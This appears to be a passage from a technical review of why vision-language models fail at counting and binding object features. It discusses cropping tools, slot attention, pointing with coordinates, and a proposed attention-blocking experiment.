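Cropping should help under both the interference and encoder accounts, because it removes neighbouring objects and adds detail. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), OpenAI's o3 made it popular to let a model crop and zoom as it reasons, and several groups have since trained open models to do the same with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

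The improvement after such training may not come from the crops. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates gains caused by the tool from gains in what the model can do without it. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) summarises the result as showing that most of the improvement came from the model's own learning and little from mastering the tool. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) points to a comparison in which training one of these models on reasoning in text, with no extra views of the image, produced strong gains, but adds that crops may still be necessary in some cases. These studies mostly concern small details in large images, so they don't directly test binding.

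Cropping did little to improve counting in the tests by Jia and colleagues. When Qwen3-VL-32B was given only the cropping tool, its accuracy on a mix of dots and photographs fell from 32% to 25%, although it made several crops per image. Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 25% to 28%, but it rarely used the tool. Qwen3-VL-32B's result suggests that lack of detail was not the main problem, though its crops may have been badly chosen, and objects cut by the edge of a crop are easy to count twice. When a program instead divided each photograph into four overlapping tiles and added up the model's results, Flash-Lite's accuracy was 3%, partly because of this double counting.

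### Object slots

Serial processing isn't the only way to keep objects apart. Campbell and colleagues suggest object slots as an alternative. A slot is a vector reserved for one object, and the network fills all its slots at the same time. In slot attention, the best-known version, the slots compete for each patch, as the queries do in object-centric CLIP:

weight of slot *i* on patch *j* = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ₘ·*k*ⱼ)

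If a patch of the red square scores 4 with one slot and 0 with another, the first slot gets 98% of it and the second gets 2%. The red square and the blue circle are then in different vectors, so the model can use the same features for both without mixing up the objects.

Slots would be a useful test of the interference account because they separate objects without extra steps or text. If they removed the errors, a model wouldn't need to process objects one after another to bind their features. Campbell and colleagues note that slot-based methods had greatly improved visual reasoning in smaller networks, but that nobody had yet built one at the scale of a VLM. The closest result comes from the object-centric version of CLIP, where removing the competition between queries lowered the score by only three points. Slots are also limited in practice because a network needs at least one per object,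 so 50 letters would require 50 slots. It also has to assign identical objects to different slots by position alone.

### Does a serial remedy identify the cause?

An improvement from going through the objects in turn doesn't by itself show that they were interfering. The interference account predicts the gain because the model attends to one object at a time. The readout account predicts a gain too, because the model writes intermediate results as text and can then count or compare them in the form that language models handle best. The encoder account predicts one whenever the remedy provides more image detail. And some tasks may simply need more computation than one pass allows. The remedies and controls differ in which of these they add:

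| Change | More image detail | More computation | Intermediate results in text | One object at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Cropping | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly |
| Row of dots before the answer | No | Yes | No | No |
| List of objects without coordinates | No | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Pointing with coordinates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

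When pointing removes errors, as in the letter displays, a weak encoder can't have caused them, because the image tokens stay the same. The row of dots and the failure of untrained reasoning to improve counting both suggest that extra computation alone isn't enough. The rest of the gain comes from text, from attention to one object at a time, or from both.

When counting, the trained models get their totals largely from the lists they write. They gave almost the same totals when the image was black, and most of the wrong totals came from misreading their own lists. Attention must still play a part in writing correct points. Visual search is better evidence for interference, because the answer is "yes" or "no" and the model doesn't have to produce an unfamiliar number. In visual search, pointing kept the model accurate with more targets and shifted attention from the distractors to the target.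 But the trained model that answered immediately was nearly as accurate with a single target, so the experiment doesn't show that the task requires serial processing.

A more decisive experiment would separate the objects without adding any steps. Researchers could have a model that answers immediately search for a green L, blocking its attention to 15 distractors that share a feature with the target in one condition and to 15 that share none in the other. The image tokens, the amount of computation and the text would be the same in both conditions. If accuracy recovered only when the similar distractors were blocked, those distractors were causing the errors. If it recovered equally in both conditions, the number of objects was the problem. If it recovered in neither, the problem was in the target's own tokens or in the readout.
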